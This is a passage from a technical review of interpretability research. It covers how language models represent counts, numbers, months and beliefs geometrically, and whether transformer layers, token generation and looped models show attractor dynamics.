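Shai and colleagues fitted a linear map from the final layer's 64 numbers to the correct probabilities. The mapped activations reproduced the fractal pattern the theory predicted. The pattern emerged gradually during training, and it remained when the researchers fitted the map to 20% of the inputs and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled which belief belonged to which input, the map sent every activation to the centre of the triangle. This control shows that the fitting could not impose the pattern on unrelated activations.

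The network also represented distinctions that were unnecessary for predicting the next token. A second source had 36 belief states, some of which gave the same next-token prediction. Distances between activations, taken across all layers, matched distances between beliefs (R² = 0.95) much better than distances between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31).

Ordinary inputs therefore do produce intermediate beliefs in these networks, but the beliefs from the three-state source form a fractal rather than a smooth surface. The evidence that the network uses this geometry is also incomplete, because a linear map shows only that the information is present. Later work by Sarfati and colleagues adds steering, using Llama's estimates of a mean and standard deviation, which can take any value in a range.

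Colour and temperature allow the same kind of test. Bhalla and colleagues recovered groups of dictionary directions for both, but a curve through a few named colours or whole-number temperatures could have the same gaps as the weekday ring. To check for gaps, researchers could fit a curve without teal, see whether teal's natural activations fall between those for green and blue, and then steer to the predicted point to see whether the model's answers suit teal. For temperature, the point halfway between 20 °C and 22 °C should produce the answers for 21 °C. The question should have an answer that changes gradually, such as a conversion to Fahrenheit, so that a sudden jump would be evidence against continuity. Weekdays don't allow this test because there is no eighth day to leave out. Gupta and colleagues suggest that discrete concepts like weekdays may be especially likely to show separate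 states, and they leave colour to future work.

Even when a variable is continuous, the points between two nearby activations may not represent any of its values. In the car simulation that Wurgaft and colleagues studied, the curve representing the car's position bends round until its two ends almost meet. The left wall and the goal therefore have neighbouring activations, although they are at opposite ends of the track. A short step across the gap between these activations would skip the positions in between.

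## Whether the model computes with the shape

To test the computational-use claim, researchers have to find the weights that read a representation and determine whether the operation those weights perform would fail if the same values were arranged differently. Gurnee and colleagues did this for character counting in Claude 3.5 Haiku and found that the model computes with the shape. When Feucht and colleagues ran the same kind of test on calendar questions in Llama 3.1 8B, they found that the model doesn't use the circle of months to do the addition.

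### Counting characters

Much of the text that language models learn from, including source code, archived emails and court rulings, has a fixed line width. To predict such text, a model has to predict where the lines break. Its input tokens aren't labelled with their length, so it has to work out how many characters the current line holds, how wide the lines are and how long the next word is. In the main example, lines have at most 50 characters and the current one has reached 42. The next word should be "aluminum", which needs ten characters with its space and full stop, so the line has to break first.

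Gurnee and colleagues rewrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line of a passage, Haiku predicted line breaks in the right places with high probability. The count curve lies almost entirely in six dimensions, and ten dictionary directions cover it in overlapping ranges, which are wider at higher counts. For most counts, two of the ten are active, and blending two or three neighbouring directions closely reproduces the averages. Dictionaries of different sizes divided the curve in nearly the same way, so the division is unlikely to be an accident of one training run.

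The curve bends so much because the model packs 150 counts into a few dimensions. Ideally, the activation for each count would be similar to those for neighbouring counts and unrelated to the rest, but that would take far more dimensions. As with the months of the year, the ideal pattern of similarity is a sum of waves, and a model with less space keeps only the strongest ones. Suppose the counts lay on a closed loop and the model had five dimensions, enough for a constant and two sine–cosine pairs. If all five had equal weight, the similarity between two counts separated by an angle d would be

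(1 + 2 cos d + 2 cos 2d) / 5

This equals 1 for identical counts, falls to 0 at 72° and about −0.25 at 108°, then rises to 0.2 at 180°. In three dimensions, a curve with these similarities ripples. Gurnee and colleagues call the rebound "ringing" and found it when they compared the average activations for different counts directly. They also simulated 100 points on the surface of a sphere in six dimensions. Each point attracted its six nearest neighbours on either side and repelled the others, and the points settled into a rippling curve.

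### Rotation as comparison

Newline tokens carry a similar curve for the line width. To detect that a line is nearly full, the model has to compare the count at the current token with the width stored at an earlier newline. Attention heads are suited to this because they compare tokens in pairs. If x is the activation at the current token and y is the activation at an earlier one, a head computes the score

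(W_Q x) · (W_K y)

and moves more information from the tokens with higher scores. W_Q and W_K are matrices of weights that stay the same for every text.

A simplified case shows how rotation can measure the space left on a line. Suppose lines never exceed 30 characters, and the model puts a count of i at an angle of 6i degrees on a circle and a width of k at 6k degrees. If the head's weights rotate the count by 30°, the score is

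cos(6(k − i − 5)°)

The score peaks at 1 when exactly five characters remain, so the same rotation works for every width. For a width of 30, the score is −0.5 at a count of 5, 0.5 at a count of 15 and 1 at a count of 25. For a width of 20, it peaks at a count of 15.

If the model stored the count and the width as lengths along a straight line, the score would be proportional to their product. With a count of 15, the product is 450 for a width of 30 and 300 for a width of 20. The line of text with more room left would get the higher score, so no threshold on the score could detect the end of a line.

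Gurnee and colleagues looked for this rotation in Haiku's weights. They trained a probe for each count and each width, which gave every value a direction in activation space. In the residual stream, the directions for count and width align best when the two numbers are equal, but their cosine similarity is at most about 0.25 (1 means they point the same way). After one head's W_Q and W_K act on the directions, the similarity rises to about 1, and the best match for each width is a slightly smaller count. The head therefore attends to the newline when the line is almost full. A random head from the same layer produced almost none of this pattern.

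Unlike a circle, Haiku's count curve bends through six dimensions, and most such curves have no linear map that slides them along themselves. A curve built from sine–cosine pairs has one, because a matrix can rotate each pair by its own angle, which moves every point the same distance along the curve. Gurnee and colleagues found that sine and cosine waves explain at most 10% less of the variance in Haiku's curve than the same number of principal components, which explain as much as possible. The match is imperfect partly because the curve represents higher counts more coarsely.

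The number of counts makes this much stronger evidence of computational use than any experiment on seven weekdays could be. In a six-dimensional space, choosing where a linear map sends six independent points fixes where it sends all the others. If Haiku's counts lay in scrambled order in those six dimensions, a matrix could align six of them with the right widths, but the other 144 would generally end up in the wrong places. The head's rotation works because the counts are in order along a suitable curve. The argument is not conclusive, because 5% of the variance lies outside the six dimensions. It doesn't apply to weekdays, because some matrix can usually move the seven centroids into any arrangement.

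Measuring the remaining space precisely takes more than one rotation. The first of the heads that Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads gives similar outputs when 5 and 17 characters remain. Its output changes most between 0 and 10 characters and between 15 and 20. A second head is most sensitive between 10 and 20, and a third between 5 and 15. Each head's output lies almost along a line, but their sum follows an evenly spaced curve in two dimensions. After finding the first head, the researchers correctly predicted that there would be others, because a single head cannot add the necessary curvature.

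The model must then check whether the next word fits. Late in the network, the number of characters remaining and the length of the next token vary along nearly perpendicular directions. If the activation is roughly the sum of one point for each quantity, a flat boundary can separate the cases where the word fits from those where it does not. On real text, a boundary fitted to the averages ranked a random place where the line should break above a random place where it should not 91% of the time (an AUC of 0.91).

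Several attention heads build the count curve. Each tends to attend to the previous newline for a certain number of tokens and then spreads its attention over recent tokens. This gives a rough token count, which the head converts to characters at about four per token and corrects for unusually long or short tokens. In the first layer, each head's output lies nearly along a line, and the curve appears only in the sum of the outputs. Five heads in that layer predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads across the first two layers raise this to 0.97.

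### Ablations, substitutions and an illusion

Gurnee and colleagues tested the count subspace by removing it from one early layer, a procedure called ablation. The model's predictions became much worse where the next token was a newline and changed little elsewhere. They then changed the count in the aluminum example by subtracting the average activation for the true count and adding the average for a different one, for the last two tokens in three adjacent layers. This changed whether the model predicted a line break, and the six dimensions were enough to produce the effect. A similar substitution worked for the number of characters remaining.

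These substitutions, like swapping one weekday's centroid for another's, support the causal-content claim. They would work with the counts in any order, so they don't show that the model computes with the shape. The evidence for that comes from the weights, and the experiments show that the model's line breaks depend on the representation those weights read.

Gurnee and colleagues also looked for text that would disrupt the mechanism. Some heads that normally attend from one newline to the previous newline also attend to "@@", which marks positions in records of code changes. The researchers predicted that inserting "@@" into ordinary prose would draw these heads' attention away from the previous newline and disrupt the count, even if the line length stayed the same. The insertion did disrupt the prediction of a line break, which had a probability of 0.79 in the original text.

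As a control, they inserted 180 pairs of characters at the same positions. Most had a moderate effect, and the newline usually remained the most likely token. The few pairs that caused a large drop mostly came from code or served as separators, such as ">>" and "}}". The drop correlated with how much the inserted characters disrupted the counting heads' attention. The researchers compare the effect to visual illusions in which misleading context changes how long a line looks. The experiment supports their account of how the model counts but does not test the rotation that compares the count with the width.

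### The comparison with place cells and boundary cells

Gurnee and colleagues compare the ten count directions to place cells in an animal on a straight track, since both the directions and the cells each respond over a limited range of positions. They compare the directions for characters remaining to boundary cells, which fire when an animal is a certain distance from a wall. They also note that brains represent larger numbers more coarsely, as Haiku does with character counts. They acknowledge that the analogies are imperfect.

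Comparing the count directions to place cells is reasonable as a description of tuning curves, though some of the resemblance comes from the method. A place cell is a physical neuron whose firing an experimenter can record, whereas the count directions come from a sparse dictionary, whose training encourages each direction to cover a limited range. Similar tuning is also little evidence of a similar mechanism. Haiku computes the number of characters remaining by comparing a count with a width stored at another token, and we can't tell from a boundary cell's response whether the brain makes any such comparison.

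### Clocks and pizzas

Rotation also seems a natural way to add months on a circle. Researchers had good reason to expect a language model to use it, because small networks trained only on modular addition learn to represent numbers on circles. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how one such network, a one-layer transformer, appeared to use these circles. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) named this method the clock algorithm and described another that starts from the same circles.

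Their networks added whole numbers from 0 to 58, starting again from 0 after 58. A network represents each number a as a point

E(a) = (cos wa, sin wa)

where w is a multiple of 2π/59. The clock algorithm adds the angles of the two inputs, using identities such as

cos(wa + wb) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb

The network then gives each possible answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest for the correct answer. The trigonometric identities require the network to multiply its inputs, which attention can do.

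The pizza algorithm averages the two points instead:

(E(a) + E(b))/2 = cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

On a 12-hour dial, the midpoint between 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2. The midpoint between 6 and 10, which also add up to 4 on the dial, lies in the opposite direction, towards 8. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, and the space around each line resembles a pair of opposite pizza slices. To get the sum, the network only has to find which pair of slices contains the midpoint, which it can do with simple operations like taking an absolute value.

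This method works poorly when the inputs are on opposite sides of the circle, because they cancel. The midpoint between 1 and 7 is the centre of the dial, and so is the midpoint between 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. The score for each answer is the clock's score multiplied by |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, which shrinks as the inputs approach opposite sides. Networks compensate by using several circles that place the numbers in different orders, so a pair that cancels on one circle need not cancel on another. In one network, a single circle gave 32.8% accuracy and three gave 91.4%.

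Zhong and colleagues used this extra factor to tell the methods apart. They studied a network whose attention could not vary with the input, kept only one circle at a time, and compared the network's scores with both formulas. The pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the scores, and the clock formula about 75%. In a network with ordinary attention, the score for the correct answer depended much less on the difference between the inputs. Both networks had circles of numbers, so plotting the circles could not have shown which method each network used.

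Later work disputes whether these are two different algorithms. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) found that both networks approximate the Chinese remainder theorem, which says that a number can be identified from its remainders after several divisions. Each group of neurons narrows the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced numbers, and together the groups single out one.

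Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, examined the inputs to the neurons after the attention layer. Each neuron's input is approximately

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ′)

where φ and φ′ are constants for that neuron. If φ and φ′ are equal in every neuron, the points for all pairs of numbers fill a disc, as the midpoints in the pizza algorithm do. If they are independent, the points form a torus. Across hundreds of trained networks, those with fixed and ordinary attention both produced discs, and so did the published network that was supposed to use the clock. Networks that received the two inputs side by side, without adding them first, produced a torus. Later layers turned either shape into something close to a circle, though persistent homology sometimes reported a disc because the hole was small.

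Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock algorithm is possible in theory but does not arise in practice. The two original networks still differed in how strongly their scores depended on the difference between the inputs, so sharing a geometry at one layer does not make them identical. The dispute does not call the role of the waves into question. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) tested that role directly in small models trained on modular arithmetic. The models could still do the task when left with only the average and five wave components of their activations at the equals sign, and the paper found that these components were also necessary.

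### The number helix

Large language models learn arithmetic from ordinary text, where most addition does not wrap around. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found circles in their representations of numbers too. They studied three models, with most of the analysis on the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, and looked for regular patterns in the activations for the numbers 0 to 360. The strongest repeated every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. They added a period of 100, because it was also prominent and fits the decimal system, and a straight line for overall size. The representation of a number a is then a weighted combination of nine functions:

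a, cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

Each cosine–sine pair is a Fourier feature with period T. Kantamneni and Tegmark call the combined shape a generalised helix, because one circle plus a straight line would make an ordinary helix. A number's position on the period-10 circle gives its last digit. Whole numbers fall on only two points of the period-2 circle, one for even numbers and one for odd.

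To test whether GPT-J uses this structure, they ran it on one problem and replaced the activation for the problem's first number with a reconstruction of a different number's activation. The table shows how much this raised the logit of the answer to the problem with the new number, at each method's best layer.

| Task | Full activation | Nine principal components | Helix | Nine powers of a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
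| a + b | 8.34 | 6.13 | 7.21 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 | 2.93 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 | 4.84 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.77 | 4.56 | 2.98 |

The helix did better than nine principal components on addition and subtraction, but worse on the last three tasks, so it is probably not the whole representation. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no causal effect. The weekday experiments lack this control. Numbers left out of the fit also landed in sensible places.

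The evidence for how the model adds is less complete. At the final token, a helix for the sum a + b reproduced the model's behaviour well, and at some layers it did better than 27 principal components. In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the two numbers to this token, MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later MLPs convert it to an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark concluded that the models use the clock algorithm, but they could not isolate the step that turns the two input helices into the output helix, and only hypothesised that the MLPs use trigonometric identities. The helix for the sum had a weaker effect in Llama 3.1 8B, perhaps because its MLPs have a different design.

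*Convergent Evolution* (2026) warns against inferring too much from the periods. Very different kinds of language model develop the same peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10. The peaks are necessary for a linear probe to read a number's remainder but not sufficient, and models with similar peaks can differ greatly in how well a probe reads it.

### How Llama adds months

Feucht and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B ordinary addition problems and questions about months, weekdays and hours, such as "What month is six months after August?" The model could answer that question by rotating August's position half a turn around the circle of months, or by adding 8 + 6 = 14 and then converting 14 to February.

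They first located the calculation with a method called distributed alignment search. The researcher specifies a variable, such as the starting month, and predicts how the answer should change if that variable takes its value from another prompt. An optimiser then searches for a small subspace where swapping activations produces the predicted answers. If the columns of a matrix R are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace, the swap is

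h′ = h + RRᵀ(h* − h)

where h is the activation in the original prompt and h* is the one in the other prompt. For example, taking only the starting month from "six months after October" and putting it into "two months after April" should make the model answer "December". The model's own weights stay fixed throughout.

At the final token, just before the MLP in layer 18, the researchers could swap the starting value or the number of steps separately. In the three calendar tasks, this gave the predicted answer for 93% to 99% of new pairs of prompts. Just after the MLP, the success rate for swapping the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points. Swapping a subspace for the answer worked there instead, with success rates from 85% for months to 98% for weekdays. Ordinary addition changed at the same place, although its two inputs were harder to separate. This MLP therefore carries out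 a major part of the calculation in all four tasks.

Feucht and colleagues could recover the circle of months at the token that names the starting month. At the final token, they could not recover it reliably until layers 22 to 25, several layers after the answer had begun to appear.

Because the search optimises for swaps that work, it could find the kind of misleading subspace that Makelov and colleagues described. Swaps between different tasks are a better test because the search was not optimised on them. The researchers took the result of "6 + 8 =" at layer 18 and put it into prompts about months, expecting "February". These swaps produced the predicted answer about as often as the model normally answers month questions correctly. The success rate was at least 40% for all three calendar tasks.

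The reverse swap is harder to reconcile with rotation around a circle of months. Putting the result of "six months after August" into an addition prompt made the model answer 14, and swaps from month questions never raised the probability of a month's name. "One month after February" and "three months after December" both give March, but the swaps produced different numbers because their sums are 3 and 15. Those sums are the same point on a circle of twelve months, so the activation must have held the sum before it wrapped around. When the model answered a month question incorrectly, the swap still revealed the correct sum 63% of the time, which means the error in those cases came after the addition.

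Sometimes the model answered 114 instead of 14. The researchers suggest that calendar questions don't require it to represent hundreds. The Fourier features they found would also make this error likely. Their periods (2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100) all divide 100, so adding 100 to a number doesn't change its position on any of the circles.

The Llama results support computation with circles, but the circles represent numbers. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* explains the method with 6 + 8. Divided by 2, both numbers leave a remainder of 0, so their sum does too. Divided by 5, they leave 1 and 3, so their sum leaves 4. Divided by 10, they leave 6 and 8, which add up to 14, so their sum leaves 4. Circles with longer periods distinguish 14 from other numbers that leave the same remainders, such as 4 and 24.

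Feucht and colleagues traced this addition to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in the layer-18 MLP, by searching for neurons that write strongly into the subspace for the answer. They then zeroed either these neurons or all the others in that MLP. The calendar results below cover steps of up to one full cycle.

| Task | Accuracy, unchanged model | Only the 28 neurons active in the MLP | The 28 neurons set to zero |
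|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 92% | 90% | 41% |
| Months | 81% | 78% | 37% |
| Hours | 93% | 81% | 51% |
| Addition | 95% | 86% | 24% |

The neurons fall into groups, one for each period. A neuron with period 5 responds in a pattern that repeats every five numbers and writes to the period-5 circle. Within a group, the neurons' outputs add up to a vector that points to the correct remainder. Each neuron in Llama's MLPs multiplies two readings of the activation. In 17 of the 28 neurons, one reading mainly follows the starting value and the other mainly follows the number of steps, at least for questions about hours. The trigonometric identities require multiplying these two inputs. These measurements explain much more of the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate.

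Steering is weaker evidence than the ablations and the swaps between tasks, because it involved enlarging the circles. Feucht and colleagues trained probes for the Fourier features on ordinary addition, then used them to set the sum in calendar questions to a new value. On average, this moved the answers to the intended month, day or hour. But they had to make each circle ten times its natural size, far outside the activations that ordinary prompts produce. Results also varied between prompts, as steering worked for most targets with "seven months after January" but largely failed with "three months after January". The researchers take this as a sign that the features do not fully override later computation. Goodfire acknowledges in a note that the story is "incomplete" for this reason, but concludes that "the proof is in the steering".

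Weekdays fit the account less well. The swaps made sense only if Monday counted as 5, while steering worked best if Saturday counted as 0, which would make Monday 2. The researchers chose both numberings after seeing the results, and they have no good explanation for the difference. The ablations show that the same neurons matter for weekday questions, but it remains unclear how the model numbers the days.

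Llama makes more errors on questions that run past the end of a cycle, which is further evidence against rotation around the calendar circles. With steps of up to two full cycles, it answered every month question correctly when the sum was 12 or less, but only 55% when the sum was higher. Accuracy fell from 100% to 61% on hours and from 95% to 65% on weekdays when the sum passed the end of the cycle.

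These results are consistent with the experiments in which Engels and colleagues changed the answer by moving a day around the weekday circle. The model has to read the starting day before converting it to a number, and the circle can supply that day without taking part in the addition. The circle of months could also have a role after the addition, since it appears at the final token a few layers later. Feucht and colleagues did not study how the model converts 14 to February, and they tested only one model, using only questions that count forwards.

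## Where the comparison between brains and transformers fails

Of the six claims, the attractor claim is the hardest to carry over from brains to language models. It concerns what a system does after its state is disturbed, when no input holds it in place, so it applies only to systems whose state changes over time under their own rules. In an ordinary transformer, either the sequence of layers or the sequence of tokens could stand in for time. Some newer models run the same layers repeatedly, and those repetitions are a third option. Whether the attractor claim could be true, and how to test it, depends on which of these a researcher treats as time.

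### Layers as time steps

Khona and Fiete define an attractor as the smallest set of states to which all nearby states eventually flow, in a system with no changing input from outside. The definition assumes that one rule applies at every moment. If x is the state and F is the rule, then

x(t + 1) = F(x(t))

In a transformer, each layer has its own weights, so the activation instead follows

x₁ = F₀(x₀), x₂ = F₁(x₁), x₃ = F₂(x₂), …

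and the process stops after the last layer. A point that one layer leaves in place may be one that the next layer moves, so there is generally nowhere for the activation to settle.

Different activations can still move closer together without settling. Suppose an activation is a single number, and three layers move it halfway towards 0, then 10, then −5. An activation of 8 becomes 4, then 7, then 1, while an activation of 0 becomes 0, then 5, then 0. The gap between them has shrunk from 8 to 1, but a fourth layer with a new target would move both again. If the original gap encoded the difference between Monday and Thursday, the network has also lost most of its information about the day.

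Mathematicians have defined attractors for rules that change over time, but these definitions describe behaviour over unlimited time, and Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers. Khona and Fiete draw a more useful distinction between correcting errors, which a feedforward network can do in a few steps, and keeping activity going after its input has ended, which requires recurrence. The layers of a transformer might therefore correct a noisy activation without being able to hold a value as the head-direction ring does.

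### Reports of attractor-like trajectories

In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) treated the layers of Llama 3.1 8B as time steps and tested whether a perturbed activation returns to its path. They reduced the residual stream to two principal components and moved the activation to each point on a grid in that plane. They did this at several layers and tracked the activation over the next 12 sublayers (six layers). After perturbations in the middle of the network, the activation tended to move back towards its usual path, which they describe as self-correction.

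The perturbation moved the activation within the plane but also set the other 4,094 dimensions to their average, because the activation at each grid point was rebuilt from the two components alone. Even a grid point on the usual path would have produced an unnatural activation, so the experiment needed a control that kept the natural position in the plane and averaged everything else. The experiment also used only one prompt. According to the abstract, the attractor-like behaviour occurs in the lower layers, but in the results, recovery is most robust at layers 7, 15 and 23, and paths from layer 0 are highly variable.

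Fernando and Guitchounts did include a control for another result. They plotted each number in the residual stream against its rate of change across layers and counted an average of 10.74 rotations, compared with about zero when they shuffled the layers. But any fluctuating quantity tends to rotate in such a plot, because it rises while its rate of change is positive and falls while that rate is negative. Random fluctuations with the same smoothness would be a better baseline, but neither control would test the recovery after perturbations.

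Other studies measured recovery by comparing a perturbed run with an unperturbed one. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) found that after the researchers added a vector to the residual stream, the cosine similarity between the two runs returned towards 1 in later layers. In *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026), an early intervention turned a component closely related to the model's prediction by about 102° on average. By the second-to-last layer, this difference had fallen below 2° in seven models, but it reached 4.7° in three models that use only some of their weights for each token, and about 30° in one of those three on more varied prompts.

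The angle between a perturbed activation and the original can shrink even if later layers don't correct the perturbation. Suppose an activation has length 10 and an experimenter adds a vector of length 10 at right angles to it. The cosine similarity with the original is 0.71. If later layers add 90 units in the original direction to both runs, the similarity rises to 0.995, although the added vector is unchanged. Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* that a growing residual stream can create this illusion of convergence. *Detecting the Disturbance* provides better evidence of correction with a second measurement, which showed the perturbation shrinking along the direction of the added vector.

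Even a real reduction in the perturbation may come from the input. If the experimenter changes only the last token, later layers can still copy the original information back from the other tokens. The equivalent in the compass experiments would be testing whether the bump returns while the landmark is still visible. Repeating the intervention with the attention outputs fixed at their values from the original run would show how much of the recovery depends on this copying.

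Pandey and Singh (2026), in *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers*, reported convergence without perturbing anything. They ran 150 short prompts through three small models and, for categories such as animals and vehicles, calculated

convergence index = average distance between categories − average distance within a category

The index peaked between 0.41 and 0.58 in the middle and late layers. With shuffled category labels it stayed near zero, so the models did group the prompts by meaning. But the index can rise without convergence. If the distance within categories stays at 0.5 while the distance between them grows from 0.5 to 1, the index rises from 0 to 0.5. Shuffling the layers removes the trend, as it would for any quantity that changes steadily with depth. Pandey and Singh acknowledge that their findings are observational. A figure caption in their section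 on ambiguous words refers to "mock data", so those numbers need checking.

These studies give some evidence that later layers reduce certain perturbations, but they don't show a set of states that the network would stay in if it kept running.

### What generation carries forward

Generation does repeat a fixed rule, because the same weights process every new token. At each token, an attention head computes a key, which helps determine how much attention later tokens give it, and a value, which is the information they receive. The model stores the keys and values in a cache so that it doesn't have to compute them again. *Bottlenecked Transformers* (2025) writes one step of generation as

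(hₜ, oₜ) = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ)

where hₜ is the cache, xₜ is the latest token and oₜ is the final activation, from which the model predicts the next token. The function f is the same at every step.

New tokens add entries to the cache, but *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) shows that they never alter the states at earlier positions. An edit to one entry therefore never fades or gets corrected. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) uses this persistence by editing the cache once, after the model has processed the prompt, so that the model can use the edited entry when processing every later token.

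The fly's compass maintains a direction because its neurons keep exciting one another. A transformer's cached values persist because computer memory stores them, so their persistence is not evidence of an attractor. Activations can return to a manifold only across successive tokens, if the activation at each new token copies a value from earlier tokens and removes some of the error.

There is a limit to how long ordinary transformers can pass a value along in this way. Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026), in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, consider a state that depends on the previous state and the latest input:

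sₜ = f(sₜ₋₁, xₜ)

A layer can read only what shallower layers have computed, so each new state has to appear deeper in the network than the one before. After enough updates, the model runs out of layers unless it writes the state into its text, where the first layer can read it again. A model that doesn't do this can contradict itself. When Mozer and colleagues asked a version of Gemini 3 to think of a number and respond to guesses, it indicated that the number was below 41 and then that it was above 70.

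Some updates, such as those that track direction, can be combined into one step. The current heading is the starting heading plus the sum of all the turns, so a transformer could calculate it at each token by attending to every turn in the text. It would give the same answers as a ring attractor without maintaining a heading between tokens. Haiku's character count appears to work similarly, because attention heads calculate it from the tokens after the last line break.

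To test persistence, an experimenter would change the activation at one token and then supply the same later tokens to the edited and unedited runs, so that any remaining difference must come from the cache. They would then block attention to the edited token. If the new value still affected later tokens, the model must have copied it forward. If the manifold is an attractor, the part of the edit that changes the value should survive this copying, while the part that pushes the activation off the manifold should shrink with each copy.

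*VERS* (2026) includes the first half of this test. The researchers steered a reasoning model at every paragraph break while it wrote 789 answers, totalling 1.93 million tokens. They then ran the same tokens through the model with and without the edits, and the edited states barely changed the probabilities of the tokens that followed. Most of the lasting effect of this kind of steering must therefore come from repeated steering and from the text the steered model writes.

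The same replay would help interpret studies in which a brief intervention has a long effect. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, steered only a short span starting at the last token of the prompt. Steering even a single token often preserved much of the effect of steering throughout, including the effect on the format of answers given after long reasoning. They allow that the intervention could act through both the modified states and the generated text. *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026) found that one intervention often turned a correct answer into a false one, while correcting a false answer usually required interventions over several steps. The paper interprets this as a deep attractor for false answers. But a false word stays in the text, and the model may continue consistently with it even if its activations don't tend to return to any particular state.

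Discrete tokens complicate these tests further. Suppose a perturbation lowers the most likely token's probability from 0.60 to 0.55. A model that always chooses the most likely token still chooses the same one, so the perturbation seems to disappear. If a slightly larger perturbation changes the token, the perturbed and unperturbed texts may soon have little in common. Token selection can therefore make the same system look stable after one perturbation and chaotic after another. *Chaos in reason* (2026) reports signs of chaos in generation, including diverging trajectories. A researcher could hold the tokens fixed to see how much of the divergence arises inside the network.

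The closest reported behaviour to active recovery is in McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues' *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026). In 3.8% of cases, while steering pushed Llama 3.3 70B off topic, the model wrote a remark such as "wait, that's not right" and went back to the question. Setting 26 directions from a sparse autoencoder to zero reduced the rate of repeated attempts by 25%, which suggests that specific features contribute to this behaviour. However, the question was still in the prompt, so the model had an external reference to return to.

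### Models that repeat the same block

The attractor claim applies most directly to looped transformers, which run the same block of layers many times before predicting a token. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained one with 3.5 billion parameters, called Huginn. Its state s follows

sᵢ₊₁ = R(e, sᵢ)

where R is a block of four layers, e is a representation of the input text, and the starting state s₀ is random. Both R and e stay the same from one loop to the next, so the state can settle, and experimenters can run the loop for as long as they like.

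Geiping and colleagues did not train the model to converge, but the states for many tokens approached a fixed point. Others, such as the state for the "3" in a question about a three-egg omelette, orbited, and some drifted steadily in one direction. The same fixed points, orbits and drifts appeared when the researchers restarted the loop from different random states, a property they call path independence.

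These were selected examples, and Blayney and colleagues later measured how common each pattern was. Across the questions in a set of school maths problems, about 0.02% of tokens in Huginn failed to reach a fixed point, or 0.14% with the long system prompt that Geiping and colleagues had used. The figures depend on thresholds that Blayney and colleagues chose by eye, but orbits and drifts were rare under every setting they tried. Two of the three other models in their main comparison also converged, while the third, Ouro, kept drifting over 128 loops.

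Each layer in a repeated block reaches its own fixed point, so a plot of the state after every layer shows a closed path that the model retraces on every loop. This path is unrelated to any circular concept, such as the day of the week, but a researcher who saw only the plot could mistake it for a ring attractor.

A simplified update shows why most of these models converge:

sᵢ₊₁ = ρsᵢ + e

If ρ is 0.5, the state approaches 2e from any starting point, and each loop halves the remaining distance. If ρ is 1, the state grows by e each loop and never settles. Blayney and colleagues measured the corresponding quantity for the linear part of the update in three models that other researchers had converted from ordinary transformers, and found values between 0.45 and 0.52. They also trained small models with ρ fixed at different values. With ρ = 1, the state kept growing and predictions got worse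 when the model ran for more loops than in training, while models with a lower ρ remained stable.

This is good evidence for attractors, but not for continuous ones. A continuous attractor needs a factor of less than 1 for pushes off the manifold and very close to 1 for pushes along it, so that the system corrects errors but keeps its stored value. *Divisive Normalization Shapes Low-Rank Slow Manifolds for Continuous Working Memory* (2026) describes a network trained to remember a location that has both properties. In a path-independent system, the final state depends only on the input, so the system doesn't remember where it started. In a fly's compass in darkness, by contrast, the bump's position depends on where it was before.

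If Huginn read seven sentences, each naming a different day, its seven final states might lie in a circle. Each state would still be a separate attractor that exists only with its own input. To test for a ring, an experimenter could let the state settle with the Monday sentence as input, replace the input e with one that names no day, and keep the loop running. In a ring attractor, the state would stay at Monday's position, while a path-independent model would lose the information about Monday.

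The input would have to be neutral at every token, not only where the day appears. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) defines the state of a looped model as the activations at all positions together with their keys and values. It also reports that tokens in Huginn converge after different numbers of loops, sometimes with later tokens converging first. A perturbed token may therefore recover because it receives the answer from a neighbouring token that has already converged.

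Other looped systems do depend on where they start. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) studied a hierarchical reasoning model, which solves problems by repeatedly updating an internal state. For one problem, the researchers started the model from many different states and mapped where each one led. They found two attractors, one for the correct answer and one for a wrong answer, with a clear boundary between them. This is direct evidence of discrete attractors, since only the starting state changed.

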